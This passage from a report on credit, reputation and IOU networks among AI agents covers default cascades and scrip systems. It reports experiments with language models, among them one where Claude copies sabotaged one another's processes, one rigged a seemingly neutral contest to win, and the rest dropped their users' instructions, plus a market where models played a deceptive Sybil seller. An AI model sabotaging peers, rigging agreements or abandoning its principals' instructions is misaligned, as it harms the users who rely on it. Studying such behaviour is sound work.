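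An entry fee makes new names expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will exclude poor honest traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate limited to one per person in each market. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature reaches the letter. The person then has one lasting name in that market, and not even the intermediary knows which it is. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the person or company in charge of them, because certificates for individual programs would be as easy to multiply as the programs.

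Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a bad record should last. An agent may have broken a contract by accident, and very long records can concentrate all the business among a few established agents. They also cite a model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their own records. Cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders in that model, but traders with medium-length lives can sometimes sustain it. Permanent records are therefore not obviously the best design, even if agents can't escape them by changing names.

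### The Lemon Market

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested what language models do when one party controls several seller accounts. Their "Lemon Market" is named after economist George Akerlof's work on markets in which sellers know the quality of a used car and buyers don't. In it, 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all played by language models, trade cars for 50 rounds. K of the 12 sellers are Sybil identities, which look independent but are all controlled by one deceptive principal.

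A car in mint condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer, and one in poor condition $5,000. The deceptive principal sells only poor cars but advertises them as better, and it varies the writing style across its Sybil accounts so that they don't sound alike. In each round, a buyer sees up to five random listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and can buy one car or pass. Buyers also see their own last ten purchases, but sellers' names are hidden. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received. When a Sybil account's reputation falls below 0.3, the principal replaces it with a new account, which starts at 0.8.

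Karten and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for all the sellers and tried Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers, with three runs per setting. With three Sybil sellers, less than 5% of revenue went to Sybils for every buyer model. With nine, their share rose to between 10% and 17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers did worse than the Gemini buyers. Sybils made up three quarters of the sellers in that setting, so the buyers were still avoiding most of the fraud.

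They did this partly by buying less. Purchases fell from about ten per round when there were three Sybil sellers to six when there were nine. Some of this drop was warranted, because the number of honest sellers also fell from nine to three.

The buyers could have made better use of reputations. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the Sybil sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not systematically use this difference. Refusing every seller below 0.9 would have blocked most of the fraud, including fraud from new Sybil accounts, which started at 0.8. Honest sellers also started at 0.8, though, so if every buyer had followed this rule from the beginning, no honest seller could have made a first sale. This is Friedman and Resnick's problem in a small market. Karten and colleagues kept the starting score at 0.8 throughout, so they did not test how much a lower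 one would have deterred the fraud or hurt honest newcomers.

A sceptical-buyer prompt listed typical prices for each quality of car and warned that some sellers misrepresent their goods. In a test with six Sybil sellers and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the Sybil share of revenue by about 30% with little reduction in trade, and buyers' average losses fell to almost zero. Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, raised its detection rate for Sybil listings from 88% to 92%. The model remained cautious, and its rate of purchases from honest sellers fluctuated between 17% and 33%.

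Buyers of promised work face a problem similar to that of used-car buyers, because both must decide whether to believe a description before they can check it. Buyers of work may have a harder time. In this market, a used car's condition was obvious after each purchase, whereas a company may not notice for months that an agent checked only half its records.

### Substitutes for trust

If reputation isn't enough, the parties can add some other security. The usual arrangements leave different problems behind:

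| Arrangement | How it works | Main cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party holds the payment until the work arrives | The buyer needs the money at the start | Somebody has to judge the work |
| Collateral | The creditor keeps a deposit if the debtor defaults | The deposit sits idle, and agents without assets can't borrow | The deposit may lose value |
| Staged delivery | The parties exchange small parts in turn | More checks and delays | Either side can leave partway through |
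| Guarantor | Somebody else promises to pay | A fee | The guarantor may default too |
| Binding contract | A court or a program enforces the terms | Drafting and disputes | Nobody can write terms for every event |
| Liability of the principal | The creditor claims from the person or company behind the agent | Principals have to supervise or restrict their agents | The principal may be untraceable, bankrupt or able to deny responsibility |

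These arrangements can work together with reputation. If a default costs the debtor an immediate penalty s, such as a lost deposit, it should keep its promise when

c ≤ s + δv/(1 − δ)

An agent with a reputational limit of $18 can therefore make a credible $30 promise by depositing $12. The deposit gives it enough reason to do the work if it can. But if it goes bankrupt, the creditor gets the $12 and loses $18. A creditor who wants full protection needs a deposit of $30.

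Some of the arrangements remove the risk by requiring the agent to put up the money in advance, so it gets no credit. The law firm's agent wrote an IOU because it had used up its budget for the day. If it had had $30 to put into escrow or deposit as collateral, it could have paid. Collateral is more useful to an agent that owns something it can't easily spend, such as computing credits it will need next week.

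Staged delivery lowers the amount at risk. The translation company could deliver 20 pages, wait for the law firm to check 300 records, and then deliver the next 20 pages. Neither side would be owed more than about $3, well within a limit of $18. But the law firm needs all 200 pages this evening, and ten rounds of checking may take too long. Staging works well for work whose parts are useful on their own, and badly for a single report or a program that doesn't run until it is finished.

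A guarantor lets the creditor rely on somebody with more money or a longer record than the agent. It also gives the creditor less reason to check the agent, and the agent less reason to be careful. Friedman and Resnick make a similar point about auction sites that offer insurance. They note that escrow has significant transaction costs too. Those costs would be high for a $30 job and would rule out escrow for a $0.001 one unless a program handled nearly all of the escrow work.

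Some contracts are easy for programs to enforce. A program on a blockchain can release a payment when a deadline passes or a file arrives. If the file is a translation, though, the program can't easily tell whether it is good, so the parties still need a judge. The seller may try to manipulate that judge if it is another language model.

Making the principal liable gives someone with assets a reason to control the agent. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might have to be registered to a legally accountable person or company before they can make contracts. They explain that this is difficult because few legal systems hold people responsible for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and because an instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves it unclear what the agent had authority to promise. The alternative they describe is to make agents legal persons that can be sued, as companies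 can, and to require them to hold assets that courts could seize. Those assets would work much like collateral, and a creditor would still want to know how much an agent had before lending to it.

### How language models use contracts and mediators

Theory can explain which promises agents should keep, but language models may not behave that way. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which each player gains by letting the others down but everybody does better if all cooperate. Their instructions were to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates, the average results were:

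| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game with no support | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

In the contract version, each model proposed a contract, the models voted, and the winning contract took effect only if everybody accepted it. In a simple prisoner's dilemma from the experiment, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

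One good contract proposal was often enough, so not every model needed to be good at writing them. Mediation worked similarly, with models proposing mediators whose plans were publicly known, such as cooperating only if all the models had delegated their decisions to the mediator. The two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even after a sensible mediator had won the vote, which helps explain why contracts did better overall.

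These results are strong evidence that models can use enforceable contracts, but much weaker evidence that contracts will work in real markets. The experiment carried out the agreed payments automatically, using exact information about what each player had done, so nobody could default on a penalty or argue about the quality of the work.

The reputation results are more worrying for agents that rely on promises to strangers. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, although in theory records can support full cooperation if players are likely enough to play again. This is almost the reverse of Friedman and Resnick's dues, and a defaulter would benefit from changing its name. Also telling the models about their partners' earlier partners reduced cooperation from 32% to 23%.

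Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, chances of 70%, 80% and 90% made little difference. This fits the credit-limit formula, since cheating once gains 1 point but loses 1 point in every later round, so any δ above 0.5 makes cheating a net loss. With changing partners, however, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which no version of the formula predicts. They also cooperated less when histories were longer, possibly because they handled the extra text badly.

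Selection may improve on these averages. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, because models that handled these arrangements badly dropped out. This assumes that users can see which models do well, but the people represented by weaker agents in Project Deal did not notice that they were getting worse prices.

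### A promise that Claude agents kept

Agents sometimes keep agreements that nobody enforces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. The agents soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and began locking one another out and writing code that repeatedly killed the others' processes.

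Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In several, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest that the fastest version would win. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own version, and it proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the program as agreed.

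The losers kept a promise although they had no collateral at stake and no court could enforce it. They may have had a selfish reason, because the alternative was probably more sabotage, which would have stopped all three from finishing. They were also copies of one model, so the result may not hold between agents from competing companies. By conceding, they abandoned the instructions of their users, who had not agreed to a contest. A principal might therefore not want to be represented by an agent that honours its agreements this readily, even though a creditor would like to deal with one.

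### Who lends to agents now

Several companies already offer credit to agents, and at least two claim to have been first. Agent Credit, launched on 9 February 2026 according to Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026), lets an agent borrow and repay through Aave, a lending protocol on public blockchains. Aave's ordinary loans require collateral worth more than the loan, so the lender has little need to trust the agent, but the agent or its principal must already own the assets.

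Bank of Bots offers something closer to lending on reputation. *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (FF News, 2026) reports that the company has issued a loan to an AI agent, using a verified cryptographic identity and a credit score designed for agents. Its credit lines let agents keep working without their operators having to pay in advance for each request or computing task, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents*. The identity helps a lender recognise a returning borrower. The score is harder to assess, because a lender that has only just begun lending to agents has seen few defaults and so has little evidence of what predicts them.

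ClawCredit offers similar credit lines for computing and for services that accept x402 payments. Agents register with invite codes, according to Feedbagel's *ClawCredit Offers Autonomous Credit Lines for AI Agents*. If the codes are scarce, they make new identities harder to get and exclude some honest newcomers, as an entry fee would.

Larger lenders have begun to finance these businesses. FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments* reports that Natural, a start-up that builds payment systems for agents, has agreed a credit facility of up to $100 million with the investment firm Upper90. The money will support Natural's payments and its own lending. Upper90 is lending to a company it can take to court, and Natural then has to decide which agents or operators to trust with the money.

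These are all young companies' descriptions of their own products, so they show that credit for agents exists but not how often agents repay it. Bulow and Rogoff's argument suggests that an agent has good reason to repay an unsecured credit line while it needs the line to keep running, but that the threat of losing the line means little once the agent has saved enough to buy its own computing. The lender then has to rely on the operator's liability or on customers who would stop dealing with a defaulter.

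## Networks of IOUs and chains of default

A lender has to judge whether the borrowing agent will repay. This gets harder once agents hold one another's IOUs, because a borrower may need payments from others to meet its own debts. IOUs can let agents trade with strangers, but they can also spread the effects of a default to agents that never dealt with the defaulter.

In a credit network, each agent is a node, and a link from X to Y records how much X will accept in IOUs from Y. According to *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015), at least four groups of researchers invented this model independently, for purposes as different as running auctions and stopping spam.

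### How strangers pay each other

Suppose that the law firm wants $20 of scanning. The scanning company doesn't trust the law firm, but it accepts up to $50 in IOUs from the translation company, which in turn accepts up to $30 in IOUs from the law firm. The law firm gives the translation company an IOU for $20, and the translation company gives the scanning company an IOU of its own for $20. The scanning company then does the work. The payment changes how much each company can still pay the next:

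| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning company accepts from translation company | $50 | $30 |
| Translation company accepts from law firm | $30 | $10 |
| Translation company accepts from scanning company | $0 | $20 |
| Law firm accepts from translation company | $0 | $20 |

The last two amounts appear because a company will take back its own IOUs as payment. If the scanning company later buys $20 of legal advice, it can return the translation company's IOU, the translation company can return the law firm's, and all four links go back to their original amounts. The total credit stays at $80 throughout.

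A second $20 payment from the law firm would fail on this route, since the translation company will accept only $10 more from the firm. The law firm could send the other $10 through a different intermediary if it had one. In general, a payment fails when the available routes together can't carry it. Computers can check this quickly by finding the largest flow through the network, which is a standard problem. Dandekar, Goel and colleagues (2010), in *Liquidity in Credit Networks*, also proved that the choice of route doesn't affect which later payments succeed, so agents don't need to plan their routes around future trades.

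Under this arrangement, an agent holds IOUs only from issuers it has chosen to trust, so it doesn't have to guess which IOUs others will take. That difficulty stopped the agents in Krishnan and Imas's experiment. The arrangement also limits fraud. An attacker can open a thousand accounts and have them extend one another unlimited credit, but it can't take more from honest agents than the credit they have agreed to extend to those accounts.

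### How often payments succeed

Dandekar and colleagues studied what happens when random pairs of agents keep making payments of one unit. Each link has c units of credit in total, which payments shift back and forth between its two ends. A link therefore has c + 1 possible positions, from all the credit at one end to all of it at the other, and exactly one of these blocks a payment in a given direction. If the network has no loops, all positions are equally likely in the long run, so a payment across l links succeeds with probability

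[c/(c + 1)]ˡ

With c = 9, the success rate is 90% over one link, 81% over two and 35% over ten. In a long line or ring of agents, most pairs are far apart, so the success rate falls towards zero as more agents join.

Payments succeed much more often in networks with many short routes. In simulations with 200 agents and one unit of credit per link, more than 90% of payments succeeded when agents had 25 links on average. With ten links, the rate stayed between 75% and 78% as the researchers varied the number of agents from 20 to 500. More credit per link also reduced failures. The failure rate was roughly 2/(dc), where d is the average number of links per agent and c is the number of units of credit per link, which gives about 2% for ten links with ten units each.

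With a single currency, by comparison, a payment fails only if the payer has run out of money. If n agents share C units of this currency, payments fail with probability (n − 1)/(C + n − 1). For 200 agents and the same total credit as in the simulations, payments fail only somewhat less often with a common currency than in the credit network. The rates are 7% and just under 10% with 25 links per agent, and 17% and 22% to 25% with ten. Dandekar and colleagues proved that the two systems have similar failure rates when every agent has a link to every other. For the random networks in the simulations, this is still a conjecture.

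These figures assume that each agent pays any other agent as often as it receives payments from it. This is a strong assumption for specialised AI agents. An agent that mostly buys will exhaust its credit however many links it has, and somebody must then settle its debts with money or work. The model also assumes that intermediaries pass on payments for free. *Strategic Payment Routing in Financial Credit Networks* (Cheng, Liu and Wellman, 2016) adds interest rates. Intermediaries then refuse any payment on which they would pay more interest than they receive, so some payments fail even though there is enough credit.

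Some existing credit networks need little trust. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (2019) describes the Lightning network, which speeds up cryptocurrency payments, as a credit network whose links are backed by money in escrow. The agents need to have that money first.

### Whether agents extend enough credit

In the 2010 model, the amount of credit on each link is fixed. In the 2015 paper, self-interested agents choose how much credit to extend. Extending credit makes more of their own trades possible, but they lose money if a borrower defaults. When agents trade only with neighbours they trust completely, every equilibrium maximises total benefit. Once payments can pass through intermediaries, there may be no stable outcome, and the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best arrangement. This is probably because a link also helps strangers whose payments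 pass over it, while the lender alone bears the risk.

The outcome also depends on what agents know about one another. If every agent knows the others' chances of default and extends all its credit to the safest one, the network becomes a star centred on that agent, which is also the best structure for the group. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated agents with more choices. Stars appeared again, but when defaults were common or trades brought little benefit, there was also an equilibrium where nobody extended any credit. When agents knew more about their neighbours than about strangers, they lent mainly over short distances unless defaults were rare. If trade was valuable enough for a network to form, self-interested agents captured most of the available benefit.

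In a market of AI agents, the centre of a star network would probably be a large platform or computing provider, since these already hold accounts for many agents. In the lecture *Strategic formation of Credit Networks*, Goel (2022) points out that a central hub makes a network efficient but less robust.

*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) proposes a stricter structure for borrowers who use pseudonyms. A newcomer needs a sponsor to give it part of the sponsor's own borrowing limit. Suppose a trusted "seed" account with a limit of $100 passes $40 of that limit to X, and X passes $15 to Y. The three accounts can now borrow $60, $25 and $15. The total is still $100, so Y cannot borrow more by splitting its $15 among a hundred new accounts.

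If Y borrows $15 and defaults, the loss passes back through its sponsors. The amount the seed has passed to X falls from $40 to $25, and the seed's own budget falls from $100 to $85. X can still borrow $25 and the seed $60, because the default cancels only the credit they had passed on. Borrowers can raise their limits by repaying loans. They can't profit by repaying a few loans and then defaulting, as long as each increase is no larger than the interest they paid to cover the risk of default. Estevez's design depends on seed accounts that are trustworthy from the start, and the proofs don't cover shocks that hit many borrowers at once.

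### How one default causes another

The credit-network papers treat losses as local, meaning that only agents that extended credit to a defaulter lose money. If the law firm defaults on its $20 IOU, the translation company loses $20, and the scanning company loses nothing as long as the translation company can find another $20 to honour its own IOU. If it can't, the scanning company also loses money, even though it had extended no credit to the law firm. Dandekar and colleagues left such cascades as an open question in 2010.

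Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, had already shown how to calculate who pays what in such a cascade. Suppose that all debts fall due at once. Agent i has eᵢ of its own, owes Dᵢ in total and pays pᵢ. Write sⱼᵢ for the share of agent j's debts that it owes to agent i. Then

pᵢ = min(Dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢpⱼ)

In words, each agent pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, including what others pay it. A defaulter hands over everything, and its creditors share this in proportion to their claims. Since each payment depends on other payments, the solution is a fixed point, a set of payments that satisfies the equation for every agent at once. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and, under mild conditions, is unique.

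They find it with what *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) calls the fictitious default algorithm:

1. Assume that every agent pays in full.
2. Find the agents that can't pay in full even so, and mark them as defaulters.
3. Keep everyone else at full payment and solve the equations for what the defaulters can pay.
4. If these lower payments make anyone else default, mark them too and repeat step 3. Otherwise, stop.

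With n agents this takes at most n rounds. Agents that default in the first round would have failed even if everyone had paid them, while those that default later fail because others defaulted, according to a 1999 draft of the paper that Bleicher (2010) filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*.

Take four agents, A, B, C and D, where D has no debts:

| Agent | Has | Owes | Receives | Pays |
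|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 to B | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 8 to C | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 6 to D | 5 | 6 |

If everyone paid in full, B and C would each have 11, so only A defaults at first. A pays the 4 it has. B then has only 5 and owes 8, so it also defaults and pays 5. C has 8, pays D in full and keeps 2.

A's default costs its creditor, B, 6. B would have had 3 left after paying its debts, so it absorbs 3 of the loss and passes the other 3 on to C. C would have had 5 left, so it can absorb the rest. If C had started with nothing, its cushion would have been only 2, and it would also have defaulted, paying D 5 instead of 6. A default therefore spreads until it reaches agents with large enough cushions.

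The agents in this example start with 8 units between them and end with 8, of which C has 2 and D has 6. Real defaults, however, waste resources on disputes, delays and hurried sales. *Credit Network Modeling and Analysis via Large Language Models* (2025) gives a version in which a defaulter can use only a fraction of its assets and of what it receives. If that fraction is a half, A pays 2, B has 3 and pays 1.5, and C has only 4.5. C now defaults even with its original 3 units, and D gets 2.25 of the 6 it was expecting. The other 5.75 of the original 8 units are lost. *An Axiomatic Viewpoint on the Rogers–Veraart and Suzuki–Elsinger Models of Systemic Risk* (Kabanov and Sidorenko, 2022) likewise finds that default charges amplify crises.

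Chains can be much longer in larger systems. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) simulated defaults using real debts and shareholdings among euro-area banking groups, and found one group whose default set off 43 more.

### Dense networks and large shocks

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that spreading an agent's losses over more creditors is safer only up to a point. The paper compares networks of n identical banks that owe one another the same total amounts in different patterns. In a ring, each bank owes all its interbank debt to one neighbour. In a complete network, each bank owes an equal amount to every other bank. Each bank also has outside debts, such as wages and customers' deposits, which it pays first.

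Suppose ten agents would each normally have $10 left after paying their debts. One of them loses $75. Its $10 covers part of the loss, and its creditors lose the remaining $65. In a complete network, each of the nine creditors loses about $7.20 and survives. In a ring, the entire $65 falls on one neighbour, which absorbs $10 and passes on $55. Five more agents default before the loss shrinks to $5, which the next agent can absorb.

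The threshold is the sum of all the cushions, which is $100 here. If the first agent instead loses $120, its creditors in the complete network lose more than $12 each, and every agent defaults, as in the ring. The ten agents can absorb only $100, so outside creditors lose the other $20. If the agents had formed two separate groups of five, the unaffected group would have survived, but outside creditors would have lost $70. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for shocks above the threshold, networks containing a weakly connected group are more stable than either the ring or the complete network. They are more stable partly because outside creditors bear more of the loss.

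These results assume that the debts between banks are large enough to pass on losses. If the debts are very small, losses don't spread, however the debts are arranged. The simplest version also assumes that all banks have equal cushions against losses, whereas those of real agents would vary.

AI agents can find trading partners with little effort, so their networks could easily become dense, which would protect them from isolated failures. But several failures on the same day can add up to one large shock. For example, three agents that lose $40 each together exceed the $100 threshold. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues from theory that contagion between dependent agents also has a threshold, and that the architecture of a fleet of agents controls it. If the agents share a foundation model, however, some risk remains unless their operator prevents the initial failure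 or removes the shared dependence.

It is unclear whether agents would give enough weight to these dangers when they form links. *Network Formation and Systemic Risk* (Erol and Vohra, 2014) describes a model in which they do, because the risk of contagion is so high that each agent has to consider it. Agents seem less likely to do so when they see only their own debts and can't tell whom their borrowers depend on.

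### Netting and central clearing

Netting cancels debts that offset each other. If X owes Y $100 and Y owes X $95, they can replace both debts with a single debt of $5 from X to Y. If A owes B $10, B owes C $10 and C owes A $10, all three debts can be cancelled. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that increasing all the debts between banks by the same factor makes a network more fragile. This suggests that reducing debts through netting makes it less fragile, though they don't model netting directly.

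Netting can also prevent defaults by agents that are able to pay. Suppose X and Y each have $10, owe an outsider $10 and owe each other $50. If each waits for the other's $50 before paying anyone, both default, even though their debts to each other cancel. Programs that pay only after being paid could get stuck this way.

The chain from A to D contains no circle, but a clearing service could still shorten it. B expects 10 from A and owes 8, so its net claim is 2. C's net claim is also 2, and D's is 6. The service could therefore have A owe these amounts directly to B, C and D. A still has only 4, so it pays 40% of each debt:

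| Agent | Ends with, original chain | Ends with, after netting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 2 | 3.8 |
| D | 6 | 2.4 |

After netting, only A defaults, but D gets 2.4 instead of 6 because B and C no longer absorb any of the loss. D had agreed to trust C, but netting has replaced C with A, which D may never have chosen to trust. Netting along a chain therefore reduces the number of defaults but gives up one of the main attractions of a credit network, that agents take only the risks they have accepted.

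A central clearinghouse can fix this by guaranteeing the payments. A owes 10 to the clearinghouse, which owes 2 to B, 2 to C and 6 to D. When A pays only 4, the clearinghouse needs another 6, which it could take from collateral or from a fund that all its members pay into. If that covers the shortfall, the default goes no further. Otherwise the clearinghouse has to pass the loss on to its members, who now all depend on it.

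Someone also has to know all the debts to calculate the result. The 1999 draft notes that Kuwait's monetary authorities did this calculation after the al-Manakh market crashed, choosing the payments that satisfied as many claims as possible. A platform that records all of its agents' IOUs could do the calculation easily, but an agent could still have hidden debts on other platforms.

### When the debt is work

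The models above deal with debts that agents can pay in money or something equally divisible. Extending them to promises of work requires some inference, because an agent can't usefully deliver part of a program the way it can often pay part of a bill.

Suppose the numbers in the chain are hours of computing, and each debt is a single job that is useless until it is finished. A has four of the ten hours it needs, so B gets nothing. That leaves B with one hour instead of eight, so it can't finish its job. C has three hours and needs six. All three default and D gets nothing, although the agents have eight hours between them. In the version with default costs, this is the extreme case in which a defaulter can use none of its assets. Jobs that are easy to divide, such as checking records, are closer to the original model.

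Work may also be hard to replace with other work. A company with spare scanning can't use it to replace a missing translation, so a reserve of work protects it less than a reserve of money would. A small failure can then cause a large one. In the basic money model, an agent never passes on a bigger loss than it received. But if a court requires a $30 translation before it will consider a $10,000 claim, a missing translation can cause a loss far larger than $30.

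Having more suppliers makes a buyer safer when they can replace one another, but less safe when the buyer needs all of them. If each of nine suppliers can do the whole job, the buyer is very safe, because all nine would have to fail. If each supplies a different essential part and delivers 99% of the time, the buyer gets everything only about 91% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

Netting is also harder. A promise to check 3,000 records cancels a promise to translate 200 pages only if both sides agree on prices and no longer need the work. Credit networks have a similar problem when each agent issues its own currency. Dandekar and colleagues set all exchange rates to one for simplicity, but note that in general the rates around any circle of payments must multiply to one.

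Missing work is easier to replace when AI agents do it, because a buyer can hire another copy of the same model within seconds if the buyer has the money and the fault is not in the model. A contract could therefore require a defaulter to pay for a replacement, which would turn the debt of work into a debt of money. This helps only if the defaulter has the money and the buyer discovers the problem in time.

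Research on teams of language-model agents supports the idea that failures spread through work. *Dittany* (2026) describes how a missing result can affect every later step that needs it, while parallel branches of the same job remain usable. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that small early errors can spread until the entire task fails. Such errors may be harder to stop than missed payments, because an agent that receives faulty work may believe the debt has been paid. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents typically accept flawed inputs from one another without the sanity check a human colleague might make. However, the agents in this research were working together on shared tasks and did not owe one another anything.

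### Tests on language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a chain of IOUs between language-model agents. *Credit Network Modeling and Analysis via Large Language Models* uses language models to analyse debt networks, not to act as debtors. The nearest experiments are *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which examines coordination failures in simplified financial settings, and *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which has language models play bank depositors.

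A simple test could give four agents the debts of A, B, C and D and focus on B, which can't meet its debt but still has 5 units. The Eisenberg–Noe model requires B to pay all 5 to C, but a real agent might keep the money, spend it on its principal's other needs or pay a different creditor that it expects to deal with again. If B kept everything, C would have only 3 units and would default too, so the calculated payments are reliable only if a court, a platform or the agents' own software enforces them.

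## Tokens issued for work

An IOU's value depends on the agent that issued it. A platform can avoid this weakness by issuing scrip, tokens that an agent can earn from one member of a group and spend with any other. In effect, the whole group promises the work. If the law firm pays for its translation with a token and then goes bankrupt, the translation company can still spend the token on scanning. But no member has to accept the scanning job, so scrip fails when too few members want to earn it.

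### When to stop working

*An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) models such a group. In each round, one random agent wants a service. Each of the others has some chance of being able to provide it, and those that are able choose whether to volunteer. The system picks one volunteer at random. The requester pays the volunteer a fixed price of one token and gains utility u, while the volunteer loses a smaller amount of utility, c, by providing the service. If the requester has no token, or nobody volunteers, the request fails. Agents value tokens only for the services they can buy. Unlike in the earlier token model, an agent can hold any number of tokens.

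The best strategy is roughly to volunteer only while holding fewer than k tokens. The cost of working comes today, but an additional token makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise have run out, and the more tokens it has, the later that will be. If δ is the discount factor and T(k) is the time that an agent starting with k tokens takes to run out, the agent should work for its kth token as long as

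c ≤ u × E[δ^T(k)]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Suppose that u = 1 and c = 0.3, that waiting for its next request reduces a benefit's value to the agent by 10% on average, and that a volunteer gets work as often as it makes requests. The first token is then worth 0.90 to the agent, and the next five are worth 0.74, 0.58, 0.43, 0.32 and 0.23. The agent should work for the fifth but not the sixth, so k = 5.

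If other agents save more, more of them compete for each job, so an agent finds work less often and needs a higher threshold to keep enough in reserve. Kash and colleagues prove that a large group of patient agents has an approximate equilibrium in which everyone uses a threshold. As in the earlier model, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works. A threshold is easy to follow because an agent only has to know its own balance.

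### Ten agents with different numbers of tokens

If the agents are identical, every possible way of dividing the tokens among them is equally likely in the long run. Most of these divisions are uneven. With ten agents, k = 5 and 5 tokens in total, there are 2,002 ways to divide the tokens, and on average 64% of the agents have none. About 64% of requests therefore fail because the requester can't pay, although nearly everyone is willing to work.

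With 25 tokens, only about 16% of agents have none. With 50, the only possible division gives everyone 5 tokens. Everyone can then pay, but nobody will work, so tokens never change hands.

After a disturbance, tokens return quickly to their long-run distribution. Kash and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with a threshold of k = 5 and an average of two tokens each, starting with every agent holding either none or five. After about three requests per agent, the tokens were very close to that distribution. The result assumes that agents keep the same threshold throughout.

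### The monetary crash

In practice, agents would change their thresholds as the number of tokens changed. When tokens are plentiful, most requesters can pay and few volunteers compete for the work, so an agent can earn a token whenever it needs one and has little reason to save. With the costs and benefits above, the model gives these results for a large group:

| Tokens per agent | Threshold k | Requests that fail because the requester has no token |
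|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 67% |
| 1 | 7 | 49% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 17% |
| 2.75 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 0 | Nobody works, so every request fails |

With an average of 3 tokens per agent, no positive threshold is stable. If everyone used a threshold of 5, work would be so easy to find that each agent would prefer 4. If everyone used 4, each would prefer 3. But if nobody wanted more than 3 tokens, every agent would hold exactly 3 and nobody would work.

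Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. In a companion paper, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), they prove that such a system always has a critical number of tokens per agent. Adding tokens below that number never makes the group worse off and generally helps, because fewer requests fail and each completed service adds u − c. Above that number, the group gets nothing. The best supply is therefore just below the critical number, which is about 2.87 in this example. An operator that is unsure of its agents' costs should issue somewhat fewer tokens to leave a margin.

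Adding tokens after a crash doesn't help. The operator has to remove some or raise the price of a job, and doubling the price has the same effect as halving everyone's balance. Even then, the system may not restart if agents now expect one another to refuse jobs.

The crash also depends on the fixed price. If agents could set their own prices, Kash and colleagues would expect extra tokens to cause inflation instead. They think fixed prices are often reasonable anyway, because floating prices bring speculation, booms and busts, and require agents to negotiate a price for every job. As a compromise, they suggest that the operator monitor the system and adjust the price slowly.

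Agents' balances reveal the thresholds they use. In one example, serving costs some agents three times as much as others, and the higher-cost agents use a threshold of 13 while the rest use 20. On a logarithmic scale, the share of agents with each balance follows a straight line that breaks at 13, where the higher-cost agents stop saving.

### Agents that don't behave as expected

Some agents may want tokens for their own sake, as an AI agent instructed to maximise its balance would. These hoarders always volunteer to work, however many tokens they have, so tokens pile up in their accounts and other agents run out more often. The operator can make up for this by issuing more tokens. Hoarders also prevent a complete crash, because somebody is always willing to work for a token.

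Altruists have the opposite effect. They work for free, so others need fewer tokens, which is like adding tokens to the system. A few altruists make everyone else better off, but if there are too many, other agents can rely on free service and stop volunteering. Suppose each agent can handle 1% of requests, loses a tenth as much utility by serving a request as it gains by having one served, and is very patient. Kash and colleagues calculate that just over 1,145 altruists, a small number for a large file-sharing network, would then be enough to stop everyone else from working. In an earlier version of the paper, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007) point out that the altruists would still provide some service, but the other agents could be worse off than with no altruists. The remedy is to issue fewer tokens. Language models trained to help whoever asks could cause this problem if their operators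 let them work for free.

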